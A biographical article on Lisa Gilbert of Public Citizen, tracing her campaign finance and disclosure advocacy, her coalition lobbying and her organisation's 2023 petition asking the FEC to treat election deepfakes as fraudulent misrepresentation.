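# Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen: Career in Consumer and Democracy Advocacy, and the Turn to AI

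## Early campaigns and the fight over political money at U.S. PIRG

Lisa Gilbert is an American lobbyist and advocate who has been co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen with Robert Weissman since July 2024. She has spent much of her career working on the rules that govern political money and the ethics of public officials. In 2023 she extended that work to artificial intelligence in elections. Before joining Public Citizen, she was the democracy advocate at the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (U.S. PIRG), and before that she directed outreach campaigns for social justice and environmental groups.

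The consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971. The group lobbies Congress and federal agencies, brings lawsuits and publishes research. Its Congress Watch division does most of the lobbying, on subjects including access to justice, health and safety, ethics, campaign finance, financial policy, taxes and the federal budget (Public Citizen, 2017).

U.S. PIRG is the national office of a federation. Annenberg Classroom's *U.S. PIRG* reports 25 state groups and student chapters at about 100 colleges, and lists clean air, identity theft, drug prices, voting rights and political corruption among the causes. Nader helped inspire the first student chapters in the 1970s, so both of Gilbert's national employers trace back in part to him.

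### Outreach campaigns

In her first known jobs, Gilbert was a campaign director who organised outreach to pass legislation for organisations such as the Human Rights Campaign (a national gay and transgender rights group), the Sierra Club (a national environmental group) and Environment Washington (an environmental group in Washington State). Public Citizen's staff biography *Lisa Gilbert* covers these jobs in one sentence, with no dates, bills or results, so it is unclear how successful her work was.

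An outreach campaign tries to influence legislators through their constituents. The director picks a bill, works out which legislators are undecided, and sends staff and volunteers to find supporters in those legislators' districts. The supporters then write to the legislators, call them, ask for meetings and speak to the local press.

In September 2010, when Gilbert was U.S. PIRG's advocate in Washington, the group's Maine office called a press conference in a Bangor shop. It wanted the state's two Republican senators, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins, to vote for a campaign finance bill. The speakers were a U.S. PIRG field associate, the president of the state's League of Women Voters and the shop's owner. The League president and the shop owner could tell the senators things about Maine voters that a Washington lobbyist could not. The press advisory, which U.S. PIRG attached to Gilbert's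 statement *Washington, DC* (2010), cited a poll in which 85 per cent of Maine citizens thought it important to know who pays for political messages.

### Public money for candidates

At U.S. PIRG, Gilbert worked on good government, ethics and campaign finance. By November 2008, the group had made the financing of federal campaigns its next priority. In U.S. PIRG's *Government Integrity Reform Agenda for 111th Congress* (2008), seven organisations, including Public Citizen, called it the next major battle after the new ethics and lobbying rules they had helped to pass. U.S. PIRG also continued to pursue ethics complaints. The Washington Times (2009) reported that in spring 2009 U.S. PIRG, Public Citizen and two other groups asked a House committee to investigate whether campaign contributions had influenced three Democrats who steered spending to clients of the PMA Group, a lobbying firm.

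The groups' main proposal was the Fair Elections Now Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Arlen Specter and Representatives John Larson and Walter Jones introduced in spring 2009. The Fair Elections Now Coalition's *Fair Elections Now Act Would Break Special Interest Grip on Congress* (2009) explains that a candidate for Congress would first qualify by collecting many small contributions from the home state. The candidate would then receive a public grant and could keep raising money, with the fund adding four dollars for every dollar raised, up to a ceiling. In exchange, the candidate would have to refuse any contribution above $100. The drafters borrowed from programmes in Arizona, Connecticut, Maine, North Carolina and other states.

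Gilbert used the insurer AIG as an example when she argued for the bill. AIG had given more than $644,000 to federal candidates and parties in the 2008 election cycle, and the government had since bailed it out for $170 billion. She called the system "pay-to-play" and wanted one that "elevates the voices of ordinary constituents over the AIGs of the world". She did not testify when a House committee heard the bill on 30 July 2009, but Public Campaign and Common Cause's *Members, Experts Testify at Congressional Hearing for Fair Elections Now Act* (2009) quoted her describing it as "a realistic alternative to our current corrosive system". Arn Pearson of Common Cause testified that by most estimates the members spent more than a quarter of their time raising money.

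In the Committee on House Administration's *Democrats Add Insult to Injury* (2010), Republican members complained that Democrats would force voters to pay for politicians' campaigns. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, cited an estimate of $1.8 billion a year for all federal elections and called public financing "welfare for politicians". In defense of public financing, Susan Liss of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said after the 2009 hearing that the Supreme Court fully supported it so long as it was voluntary. That is a good answer to concerns about coercing candidates, who could turn the money down, but it is less persuasive for taxpayers who dislike the candidates receiving it.

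### What the Supreme Court changed

Until 2010, a corporation had to pay for advertisements for or against a federal candidate through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund of voluntary, limited contributions from people such as its employees and shareholders. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, and its case against the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, became a test of these restrictions.

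On 21 January 2010 the Court ruled five to four for Citizens United, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy. It held that corporations, nonprofits and unions have a First Amendment right to spend general treasury funds on advertisements that openly support or oppose candidates, provided they do not coordinate with a campaign. The ruling overturned one precedent from 1990 and part of another from 2003. Youn (2010), in *Citizens United*, illustrated the scale of the change with two figures for ExxonMobil in the 2008 election cycle: its PAC collected about $700,000, and its profits exceeded $80 billion. Youn was a lawyer at the Brennan Center, which opposed the ruling, and her comparison of what a company could spend does not indicate how much it would spend. Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, later argued that firms with products to sell would think hard before offending half their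 customers.

Much of the law survived. Corporations and unions still could not give money directly to candidates' campaigns, as SCOTUSblog's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* notes. The Court did not rule on contribution limits or public financing, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, and it upheld requirements to disclose who paid for advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election. Kennedy wrote in his opinion, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, that this transparency lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

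Reformers turned to disclosure because Congress could no longer forbid the spending, but the Court had just upheld its power to make spenders identify themselves. The existing rules also had an obvious gap. People For the American Way (2010), a liberal advocacy group, pointed to nonprofits organised under sections 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) of the tax code, roughly social welfare groups and trade associations, which were doing more and more election work without naming their backers. Viewers might learn which group had paid for an advertisement but not who had funded the group.

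U.S. PIRG responded on the day of the ruling. In *Citizens United Opinion Widens Corporate "Personhood" Rights*, a release from the Colorado group, CoPIRG, Gilbert said that the "egregious decision turns back the clock on over 60 years of precedent" and that a corporation had never been a person with voting rights. MASSPIRG, the Massachusetts group, attributed the same words to Janet Domenitz, so they were federation talking points more than Gilbert's own phrases.

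Gilbert next submitted a written statement to Congress for a House subcommittee hearing on 11 March 2010. The subcommittee was considering bills that would make companies report their political spending and seek shareholders' approval for it. The chairman, Paul Kanjorski, placed her statement in the hearing record, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Corporate Governance After Citizens United* (2010). John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told the members that corporate political money went undisclosed because corporations had no duty to report their payments to trade associations, even when an association told them that a substantial part would go to electioneering.

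### The DISCLOSE Act

Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chris Van Hollen introduced the Democrats' main response, the Democracy Is Strengthened by Casting Light on Spending in Elections (DISCLOSE) Act, on 29 April 2010. The bill would have required disclosure of the donors behind campaign advertising and made sponsors of television advertisements personally approve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disclose Act fails to advance in Senate*. The House version would also have barred certain political advertising by recipients of bailout money and companies with government contracts of $10 million or more, according to *The DISCLOSE Act Passes the House* (2010), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley.

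Some of Gilbert's allies thought disclosure was too weak a remedy. In *Congress' Response to Citizens United Must Go Further* (2010), Public Campaign and Common Cause predicted that candidates who feared a corporate attack would spend even more time courting large donors. They wanted any response to include the Fair Elections Now Act, which by then had nearly 150 supporters in the House. The Act would have offered public financing so that candidates could run without large donations, while the disclosure bill would have identified the sources of private money without limiting it.

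The American Civil Liberties Union and Republicans both raised free-speech objections to the DISCLOSE Act. The ACLU accepted disclosure of large gifts to candidates but warned in *Senate Rejects DISCLOSE Act* (2010) that people who expect exposure may keep quiet. Republicans argued that the bill was unfair as well as intrusive. In the floor debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *DISCLOSE Act* (2010), McConnell said that Democrats had drafted it behind closed doors to choose who could speak and to protect their own seats. Bennett complained that it had bypassed his committee and, despite its name, went well beyond disclosure.

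Supporters relied on Kennedy's majority opinion. Trevor Potter, a Republican and former chairman of the FEC, opened his testimony to a House committee by saying the opinion had made clear that disclosure was generally constitutional (*Testimony of Trevor Potter*, 2010). This was a strong defence of the reporting rules, but it did not cover the bans on contractors and bailout recipients. Those bans prohibited speech rather than requiring disclosure, so Bennett was right about the bill's name on that point.

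The charge of picking and choosing also had some basis, since House Democrats had written in an exemption that covered the National Rifle Association. President Obama regretted the exemptions, and the reform groups called this one objectionable. But they argued in the Campaign Legal Center's *U.S. House* (2010) that a narrow exception was no reason to kill a bill that applied to corporations, unions, trade associations and almost all 501(c)(4) groups.

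The House passed the DISCLOSE Act on 24 June 2010 by 219 votes to 206. Public Citizen's *House Approves the DISCLOSE Act* (Holman, 2010) records that two Republicans, Michael Castle and Joseph Cao, voted for it. In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes for cloture, the motion that ends a filibuster, before debate could begin. U.S. PIRG and Public Citizen both signed a letter to senators on 23 July. Four days later the cloture motion failed, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, kept the option of trying again.

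He took it in September, during the midterm campaign. A week before the vote, Public Citizen's *Most Groups Broadcasting Electioneering Communications in 2010 Elections Hide Their Donors' Identities* (2010) reported that more than two-thirds of the outside groups spending heavily on broadcast ads that name candidates close to an election had not disclosed where their money came from. All such groups had disclosed their funding sources in 2004.

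Gilbert issued her statement on 22 September, the day of the press conference in Bangor. She said the Court had left "no choice but to enact new disclosure laws". She described a "sudden infusion of secret cash" and a flood of deceptive advertisements from "front groups with innocuous sounding names". Ordinary voters could not contend with these, she argued, unless they could see the interests behind them. She said that "Educated voters make the right decisions" and called on the Senate to pass the bill. Her reasoning resembles Kennedy's, in that the advertisement may run but voters who know its source can discount it. She did not address the worry about chilled speech or the parts of the bill that went beyond disclosure.

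The Senate voted the next day, 59 to 39, one vote short. Every Democrat supported the motion, two Republicans did not vote and the rest opposed it, so the appeal to Snowe and Collins had won neither senator's vote. Roll Call's *Senate GOP Again Blocks DISCLOSE Act* (2010) predicted that the bill would wait until after the elections. After the elections, Public Citizen's *Disclosure Eclipse* (2010) counted 308 outside groups that had reported spending on them, of which 166 (53.9 per cent) had given any information about their funders. A later DISCLOSE Act also failed a cloture vote, twelve years to the day after Gilbert's statement. Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote* (2022) gives the tally as 49 to 49. The Fair Elections Now Act did not become law either, and years later U.S. PIRG was still pressing for small-donor financing modelled on it.

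### The move to Public Citizen

Gilbert left U.S. PIRG soon after the September vote for Public Citizen, which had signed many of the same letters. The Hill's *Lobbying World* gives 2010 as the year she joined. U.S. PIRG still presented her as its democracy advocate on 22 September 2010, so she would have joined between then and the end of the year. Public Citizen's announcement of 8 March 2017 credits her with "the past six years" as deputy director and director of Congress Watch. Taken strictly, that would mean a start in March 2011, but late 2010 fits just as well if the writer rounded down.

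## Lobbying by coalition at Public Citizen, from Congress Watch to co-president

Gilbert started at Public Citizen as deputy director of Congress Watch and had become its director by September 2015. The current director, Joshua Miller, leads legislative strategy and oversees the division's policy staff across all its subjects, according to Public Citizen's *Staff*. If Gilbert's job was similar, it was much broader than her work on ethics and campaign finance at U.S. PIRG.

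Gilbert became vice president of legislative affairs in March 2017. She still oversaw Congress Watch, and Public Citizen also wanted her to coordinate its approach to Congress and the executive branch across all its divisions and to work more with other groups. In 2020 she became executive vice president. Public Citizen said she would help set its priorities and act as a prominent spokesperson while continuing to head legislative affairs. She became co-president in July 2024.

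Gilbert shares the post with Robert Weissman, who had been sole president since 2009. Weissman, a Harvard-trained lawyer, came from other organisations that Nader had founded. He edited the *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about large corporations, and from 1995 directed Essential Action, a corporate accountability group. Public Citizen's *Robert Weissman, Longtime Corporate Accountability Expert and Activist* (2009) credits him with helping to make HIV drugs available in developing countries and with a leading role in the 2000 protests against the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington.

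The 2024 announcement did not assign the two presidents separate duties. On the staff list, Weissman's subjects include money in politics, regulation, corporate crime, trade, drug prices and access to the courts. Gilbert's are government transparency and integrity, financial reform, civil justice and consumer protection. Their subjects overlap a good deal, and financial reform is on both lists. The two also write a joint column in the members' newspaper, so it is often impossible to tell which of them a position came from.

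### How a coalition lobbies

Public Citizen credits Gilbert with building or running three large coalitions: the Clean Budget Coalition, Declaration for American Democracy and Not Above the Law. The organiser of such a coalition first recruits groups that have something to lose or gain from the same decision, even if they normally work on different subjects, and then drafts a demand that all of them can sign. The members then divide up the lobbying, usually so that each group approaches the legislators who already know it or who sit on the committee for its subject. Finally, the groups ask their own supporters to write and call, much as in the outreach campaigns Gilbert ran early in her career.

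In September 2015, 178 groups wrote to President Obama and all 535 members of Congress about the next year's spending bills. They objected to provisions on air quality, retirement advice, truckers' working hours, net neutrality and corporate political spending, according to Common Dreams' *Policy Riders Threaten Vital Public Safeguards, Hijack Budget Process* (2015). Gilbert called the bills "a Christmas wish list for big business". Few of the groups can have been expert in all these subjects, but they did not need to be, because their only request was to oppose any spending bill that carried such provisions.

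By December the campaign had the support of nearly 200 groups, 165 members of Congress and more than 200,000 people, according to Public Citizen's *Special Favors for Dark Money and Big Oil* (2015). In the organisation's response to the final bill, Gilbert covered campaign finance, Tyson Slocum covered oil exports, and Lori Wallach covered meat labelling.

Membership figures are a weak measure of a coalition's strength, since a group that signs one letter may count the same as one that lobbies every week. Public Citizen counted more than 200 organisations in the Clean Budget Coalition in 2016 and "120-plus" in both 2020 and 2024. Either members left or Public Citizen changed how it counted them.

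### Policy riders and the rule on corporate political spending

The Clean Budget Coalition opposes policy riders, unrelated policy provisions that legislators attach to spending bills. Congress has to pass these bills to keep the government open, and the president must sign or veto each one whole. A legislator whose measure could not pass by itself can therefore attach it to a bill that few colleagues are willing to vote down. *Forty-One Senators Call on Appropriators to Reject Anti-Environment Poison Pills*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, makes the same complaint about environmental riders and adds that riders typically do not affect federal spending. Supporters of riders can answer that the Constitution gives Congress control of public money, and that telling an agency what it may not spend money on is a normal use of that power.

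The rider that mattered most to Gilbert concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. After Citizens United, campaigners asked the SEC to make these companies disclose their political spending to shareholders. The rule would have covered the payments to trade associations that John Coffee had described to Congress in 2010. Gilbert co-chaired the Corporate Reform Coalition, a separate alliance of investors, securities experts and advocacy groups that wanted the rule. Supporters of the rule sent the SEC more than 1.2 million comments.

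In December 2015 Congress put a rider in the spending bill for the 2016 fiscal year that barred the SEC from using that year's money to "finalize, issue or implement" such a rule. The SEC kept its legal power to regulate, and the ban would end with the fiscal year in September 2016 unless Congress renewed it.

Gilbert said legislators were blocking "the most modest measures to increase disclosure of political spending". Within a week, John Coates, a Harvard law professor, pointed out in a legal opinion for her coalition that the rider did not mention planning or proposing a rule, so the SEC could still draft one. On the same day, 28 senators and 66 representatives wrote to the SEC that it was free to keep working on the rule. In Public Citizen's *Corporate Political Spending Disclosure Rule Can Proceed Despite Omnibus Rider* (2015), Gilbert urged the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, to have the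 rule "all but finalized by fall".

Coates's reading of the text was sensible, but it depended on an SEC that was willing to act. Newmyer (2015) explained in *Companies Can Shield Political Spending Thanks to Government Funding Package* that White had made clear she would not push the rule, so the rider was largely moot until a new president replaced her. *Congress Preempts SEC and Federal Contractor Political Reporting Requirements*, by Renaud and Wang, also gives no sign that the SEC was getting closer to a rule that year. A different campaign had made progress by asking companies directly to disclose their spending. Newmyer reported that more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 already disclosed at least some of their political spending voluntarily.

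Congress kept the rider's ban in the stopgap spending bill it passed in September 2016, according to a joint letter published by the League of Women Voters. In *Rider That Keeps Corporate Political Spending Secret Must Be Cut* (2016), Gilbert blamed Mitch McConnell, by then the Senate majority leader, for demanding it and promised to fight the rider again in December. Donald Trump won the presidential election six weeks after the bill passed, which ended any prospect of a new SEC chair who favoured the rule.

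By 2019 the Clean Budget Coalition was campaigning against what it called legacy riders, which Congress carries over from one year's bills to the next. House appropriators had removed the riders from their bills, and the coalition wanted the Senate to do the same, according to Public Citizen's *Appropriations Bills Should Exclude Legacy Riders That Harm the Public* (2019). The SEC has never adopted the disclosure rule.

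The fiscal year 2026 Financial Services and General Government appropriations bill still carried a related rider, which forbids agencies to make companies disclose political spending when they bid for federal contracts (Senate Appropriations Committee, bill text, 2026). In 2015, Gilbert had called on Obama to order that disclosure. Congress approved the bill in early 2026, by 217 to 214 in the House and 71 to 29 in the Senate (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Congress Approves FY 2026 Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill*, 2026).

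The coalition did better against some other riders. In December 2015 congressional leaders left three of them out of the bill. One would have removed limits on spending that parties coordinate with their candidates, another would have undone public financing for presidential candidates, and the third would have delayed a rule protecting workers from silica dust. Gilbert credited the leadership and allies in Congress. Her coalition had lobbied for these results, but many Democrats with votes to trade and a president who could veto the bill had also pushed for them, and it is hard to separate their effects.

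A rider's defeat is rarely final, because its sponsors can try again the next year. While Gilbert was executive vice president, Public Citizen counted 113 poison pill riders introduced within a week, according to Graham's *Public Citizen brings attention to ‘poison pill’ amendments in congressional bills*.

### Declaration for American Democracy and H.R. 1

Declaration for American Democracy had the more ambitious aim of passing a large new law. Its main bill, the For the People Act (H.R. 1), included the two reforms Gilbert had worked for at U.S. PIRG: disclosure by groups that spend on elections and public matching of small contributions. It also set rules on voter registration, redistricting and ethics.

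The House passed H.R. 1 on 8 March 2019 by 234 votes to 193, with no Republican in favour. McConnell refused to bring it to a vote in the Senate. The House passed it again on 3 March 2021, by 220 votes to 210, after Democrats won control of both chambers. On 22 June 2021 the Senate split 50 to 50 on whether to begin debate, ten votes short of the 60 needed. Senate Republicans later blocked a narrower version, the Freedom to Vote Act.

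Public Citizen's official biography of Gilbert says the coalition "successfully pushed for passage" in the House. The House did pass the bill, but Democrats there had made it their first priority and had the votes to pass it without any Republicans. The coalition was more useful for keeping many groups behind one large bill when each might have preferred its own part of it. To pass the Senate, the bill needed Republican votes or a change to the filibuster, and it got neither.

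The coalition kept growing anyway, from 160 members in 2020 to more than 250 when Gilbert became co-president, according to Public Citizen. In January 2026 it had over 260. Christine Wood and Allison Pulliam now direct the coalition, and Public Citizen houses it and employs its staff. In 2026 the coalition was helping to organise "Good Trouble Lives On", a July weekend of voter registration and teaching named after a phrase of the late congressman John Lewis.

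### Not Above the Law

Public Citizen and its partners set up the Not Above the Law coalition to oppose what they saw as President Trump's abuses of the rule of law. Public Citizen leads it with three other liberal groups, MoveOn, Stand Up America and the Constitutional Accountability Center. The coalition works more through public events than lobbying on bills.

In 2023 the coalition organised nearly 100 events to demand accountability for the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. On 3 August that year, when Trump appeared in court on charges of interfering in the 2020 election, Public Citizen led more than 70 rallies and press events (Public Citizen, 2024). Since the summer of 2025 the coalition has also run Disappeared in America, a campaign of peaceful protests to share the stories of people affected by Trump's immigration policies. Public Citizen lists among its demands an end to the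 deployment of the National Guard and immigration agents in targeted areas.

Public Citizen's accounts of who started these coalitions differ. According to its 2020 and 2024 announcements, Gilbert "founded" Not Above the Law and Declaration for American Democracy. In their joint column in Public Citizen (2026), she and Weissman call the organisation a co-founder of each. The second version is more plausible because several groups lead each coalition together, though Gilbert may well have acted for Public Citizen in founding them.

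### Work as co-president

Trump returned to office six months after Gilbert became co-president, and opposing his administration has been much of her work since. She began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created to cut spending and regulation, with Elon Musk in charge. On 13 January 2025, Gilbert and Weissman wrote to Trump's transition team and asked to join DOGE.

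The request was part of a legal argument. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups of outside advisers to include a fair balance of views, hold open meetings and publish their records. Gilbert argued that DOGE was such a group and that a body "helmed by a billionaire and staffed by tech bros" was not balanced. In *Trump-Musk ‘DOGE’ Advisory Group Sued for Violating Federal Transparency Law*, she told Tuhus that she and Weissman would bring a different view. They had received no answer when they sued. According to AFGE, the largest union of federal employees, a transition spokesperson replied to a similar request from an allied group, State Democracy Defenders Fund, by saying that "we have no room in our administration for Democrats".

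Public Citizen, that group and the union sued on 20 January, Trump's first day in office. Lawyers from Public Citizen's Litigation Group ran the case, while Gilbert and Weissman explained it to the press. The three plaintiffs withdrew the suit on 3 March, before the judge had ruled on whether DOGE was breaking the law, but kept the right to sue again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, other plaintiffs continued, and the government told the court that Musk was a presidential adviser and so fell under the law's exception for groups made up entirely of government employees. The suit drew attention to DOGE's secrecy, but it did not get Public Citizen a seat, any documents or a ruling.

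Gilbert was also a spokesperson for the No Kings protests, which accused Trump of governing like a monarch. She spoke for the organisers on national television on 14 June 2025, the day of the first rallies. The rallies took place in about 2,000 cities and towns, but not in Washington, where Trump was holding a military parade. In Yang's *Millions turn out nationwide for No Kings protests against Trump administration*, she explained that the organisers wanted a "split screen" between the parade and the rallies and did not want to appear to be protesting against the military.

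Public Citizen had a larger role in the next rallies, in October, as one of ten anchor organisations on the steering committee. Before the rallies, Gilbert said their purpose was "to stand in solidarity, to organize, to defend our democracy" (Michigan Public, 2025). Her colleagues recruited co-sponsors, planned the Washington event and worked on turnout. The staff list names Yint Hmu as the leader of this kind of mobilisation, so Gilbert's confirmed role was to speak publicly about the rallies and jointly lead one of the groups organising them.

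Weissman and Gilbert (2025) wrote in *No Kings* that about 7 million people attended more than 2,700 rallies on what they called the largest single day of protest in American history. Both the attendance figure and the claim of a record come from organisers, and the usual estimate for the first Earth Day, in 1970, is higher, at 20 million people.

Public Citizen filed 24 lawsuits against the administration in 2025. It also worked with partners on a statement, signed by more than 3,700 organisations, defending nonprofits against government retaliation. In autumn 2026 it sued over another advisory committee, which the Pentagon had set up to study the future of warfare (Public Citizen's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*). These were efforts by the whole organisation, and Gilbert's role in them is unclear.

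In the summer of 2026 she and Weissman returned to corporate election spending, the subject of her first years in Washington. Their column in Public Citizen (2026) reported that corporations had spent more than $500 million on the 2026 elections before the general election season began, over a third of everything they had spent since Citizens United. Gilbert and Weissman conceded that most large companies had avoided openly funding election groups until cryptocurrency firms did so in 2024, probably because they feared the reaction of politicians and customers. Senator Bennett had predicted something similar in 2010.

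Their account also suggests a limit to disclosure. The cryptocurrency firms gave to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, even though super PACs must name their donors. The advertisements were about border security or infrastructure and never mentioned cryptocurrency. Gilbert had argued in 2010 that voters could judge an advertisement if they knew who had paid for it. She and Weissman now wanted public financing and a constitutional amendment to overturn Citizens United.

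### Her reputation as a lobbyist

Most of the praise for Gilbert comes from Public Citizen and its allies. In the announcement that she had become co-president, Weissman called her "a master coalition builder." The announcement also included tributes from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Jamie Raskin, Pramila Jayapal and Raúl Grijalva, all Democrats. Warren and Merkley had signed the 2015 letter on the SEC rule, and Jayapal used her tribute to mention a bill of her own that she hoped to pass. The tributes carry some weight because legislators see lobbyists at work, but these five were already Gilbert's allies.

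The Hill has repeatedly named Gilbert one of Washington's top lobbyists, and *Washingtonian* magazine listed her among the city's 500 most influential people two years in a row. These lists are better evidence of her reputation in Washington than of her effect on any particular law.

Even the coalitions' successes are hard to attribute. One spending package for 2026 dropped all new poison pill riders, according to the *CJS EW Interior FY26 Package Fact Sheet* from Representative Escobar's office. The Clean Budget Coalition asks for this every year, but Democratic negotiators had their own reasons to insist on it.

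Critics object to the group's politics. InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the group's agenda as "left-of-center advocacy" and mentions its support for the Green New Deal and opposition to nuclear power. Gilbert herself told The Hill in 2024 that the group had always presented itself as "sort of unapologetically progressive", and that this would not change whoever became president.

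She rejects the charge that her work serves a party. Townhall's *Organizer Calls for Unity and Peaceful Protest* reports that, before the October 2025 rallies, she said the idea of democracy behind them belonged to neither Democrats nor Republicans. Public Citizen takes no corporate or government grants, and its founder ran for president against Democrats. William Donaldson, a Republican former chairman of the SEC, supported the disclosure rule she lobbied for. Even if she does not work for the Democrats, Republicans in Congress have had good reason to see her as an opponent. All ten legislators she thanked by name in the 2016 fight over that rule were Democrats, and one of her three coalitions exists to oppose a Republican president.

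## How AI entered her work: deepfakes as election fraud, 2023 to 2024

Public Citizen took up generative AI as an issue in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gilbert was then executive vice president. Her colleagues wrote the organisation's report on the technology and its petition to the FEC, and she publicly supported the petition while the FEC considered it.

### A call for a pause

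The report *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), published on 18 April 2023, grouped the harms of generative AI under democracy, consumers, inequality, workers' rights and the environment. Rick Claypool was a research director at Public Citizen, and Cheyenne Hunt worked on large technology companies in Congress Watch. They took the title from Snapchat's warning to users about its chatbot's mistakes.

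Claypool and Hunt left aside the more speculative dangers and focused on how quickly companies were releasing products. They argued that this rush would spread any harm widely and make it harder to contain. The government could make companies test their products before release and accept liability for the damage. Until it had safeguards in place, they wrote, "we need a pause".

Much of their evidence came from news stories and other groups' tests. In one test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got Google's chatbot Bard to produce false and potentially harmful text in 78 cases out of 100. That is good evidence that misuse was easy, but it doesn't show how often people misused chatbots or whether anyone believed the results.

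Gilbert was one of seven people whom Claypool and Hunt thanked for feedback and editorial contributions. Almost a year later, NBC Bay Area linked her name to the demand for a pause in *Public citizen calls for AI halt* (2024), a segment of the programme *Press Here*. Its one-line summary mentioned only her worries about the coming presidential election. Public Citizen recommended an "extended pause" on developing and deploying generative AI, so the halt in the headline is better credited to the organisation than to Gilbert.

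### The petition and the law behind it

On 16 May 2023 Weissman and Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist, sent the group's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation” Applies* (2023) to the FEC. It concerned deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video in which real people appear to say or do things they did not. On the same day the group, with Weissman as its spokesman, asked both major parties and their presidential candidates to pledge not to use deepfakes to mislead voters. Public Citizen (2023) warned that a fake video could go viral just before election day, when its victim would have no time to deny it and no convincing way to prove it was fake.

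Congress was considering a bill to require labels on AI-made political advertisements, but Public Citizen thought an existing law, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, already covered the worst cases. That law bans fraudulent misrepresentation. According to Truthout's *FEC faces calls to regulate deceptive AI in campaign ads*, the 1972 presidential election inspired the law.

Section 30124 contains two bans. The first covers candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently misrepresent themselves, or a committee they control, as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explains that "damaging" means intended to suppress votes for that candidate or party. The second bars anyone from posing as acting for a candidate or party to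 raise money.

A case from the 2000 election shows how the ban applies to candidates. The campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, mailed a letter criticising her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope identified the real sender. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, by the FEC's Republican chairman, recounts that the commission found reason to believe the campaign had broken the law.

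Public Citizen argued that a deepfake of an opponent is the same kind of fraud. It gave little more than the conclusion in May and filled in the reasoning when it filed again in July:

1. A deepfake shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
2. A rival who makes one puts words in the candidate's mouth, and so speaks or acts "for" the candidate.
3. This misrepresents who is speaking, because voters think they are hearing the candidate when the words are the rival's.
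4. The misrepresentation is fraudulent, because it is false and the rival wants voters to believe it.
5. It is damaging, because the rival made it to hurt the candidate's campaign.

The second step is the weak one, because speaking "for" someone usually means speaking as their representative, as a press secretary does. Tuchman's letter fits this meaning, since it seemed to come from the Democrats. A deepfake that a campaign posts under its own name fits only if speaking "for" a person also includes inventing that person's words.

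### From deadlock to public comment

The commissioners met on 22 June 2023 to decide only whether to publish the petition and invite comments. The FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2023) record that the motion to publish failed on a tie. The three Democrats, Shana Broussard, Dara Lindenbaum and Ellen Weintraub, voted for it, and the three Republicans, Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, voted against. The meeting, which also covered other business, lasted ten minutes.

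Dickerson said the FEC lacked jurisdiction and had asked Congress to expand it, according to Common Dreams' *'Shocking Failure': Watchdog Slams FEC's Refusal to Ban or Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2023). The Democrats answered that the FEC usually at least takes comments, and that comments might have helped it decide whether it had the authority. Weissman called the vote "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency".

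Republicans had also complained that the petition did not name the regulation it was meant to change. On 13 July Weissman and Holman filed a second petition, which named 11 C.F.R. § 110.16, a regulation that closely follows the wording of the statute. They made clear that the rule would not apply to other uses of AI in campaigns, parody that did not deceive voters, or deepfakes with a prominent label.

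This time the commissioners voted unanimously, on 10 August, to invite comments. Gilbert welcomed the decision in a statement carried by The Verge Today, saying that the need for regulation "becomes more urgent with each passing day". In PBS's *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads*, she said that under the exception for labels, candidates could prominently disclose that they had used AI to misrepresent an opponent instead of avoiding the technology. The label would tell voters that the events in an advertisement never happened. Gilbert had already spent years arguing that voters should know who paid for advertisements.

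### Arguments over the petition

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. The Republican National Committee (RNC) argued that § 30124 bans impersonation, not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. A campaign that posts fake footage of a rival under its own name has not pretended to be the rival or to work for them.

Cooksey later cited earlier cases to support this reading. In 1993 the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that invented statements by a candidate, because the mailer named its real source. In 2014 it reached the same result on a website that attacked the candidate Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested Aanestad was behind it. Cooksey thought inventing an opponent's words was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

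Weissman and Holman had already argued for the broader reading in the group's comment, submitted five days before the RNC's. They used a test for fraudulent misrepresentation from Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner. It requires a false impression of who is speaking, no disclosure that corrects it, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive. Public Citizen (2023) gave the example of a Candidate Jones who distributes a leaflet claiming that Candidate Smith thinks the sun revolves around the earth. Voters can see that the claim comes from Jones. But if Jones posts a realistic fake video of Smith saying it, voters will think Smith said it even if Jones's name is on the post. Only a label identifying the video as a deepfake would correct them.

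This explains well why naming the sponsor is not enough, but the law applies to candidates who misrepresent *themselves* as speaking for someone else, and Jones has misrepresented Smith. The RNC had the better reading of the text, even if it leaves a gap that Congress might want to close.

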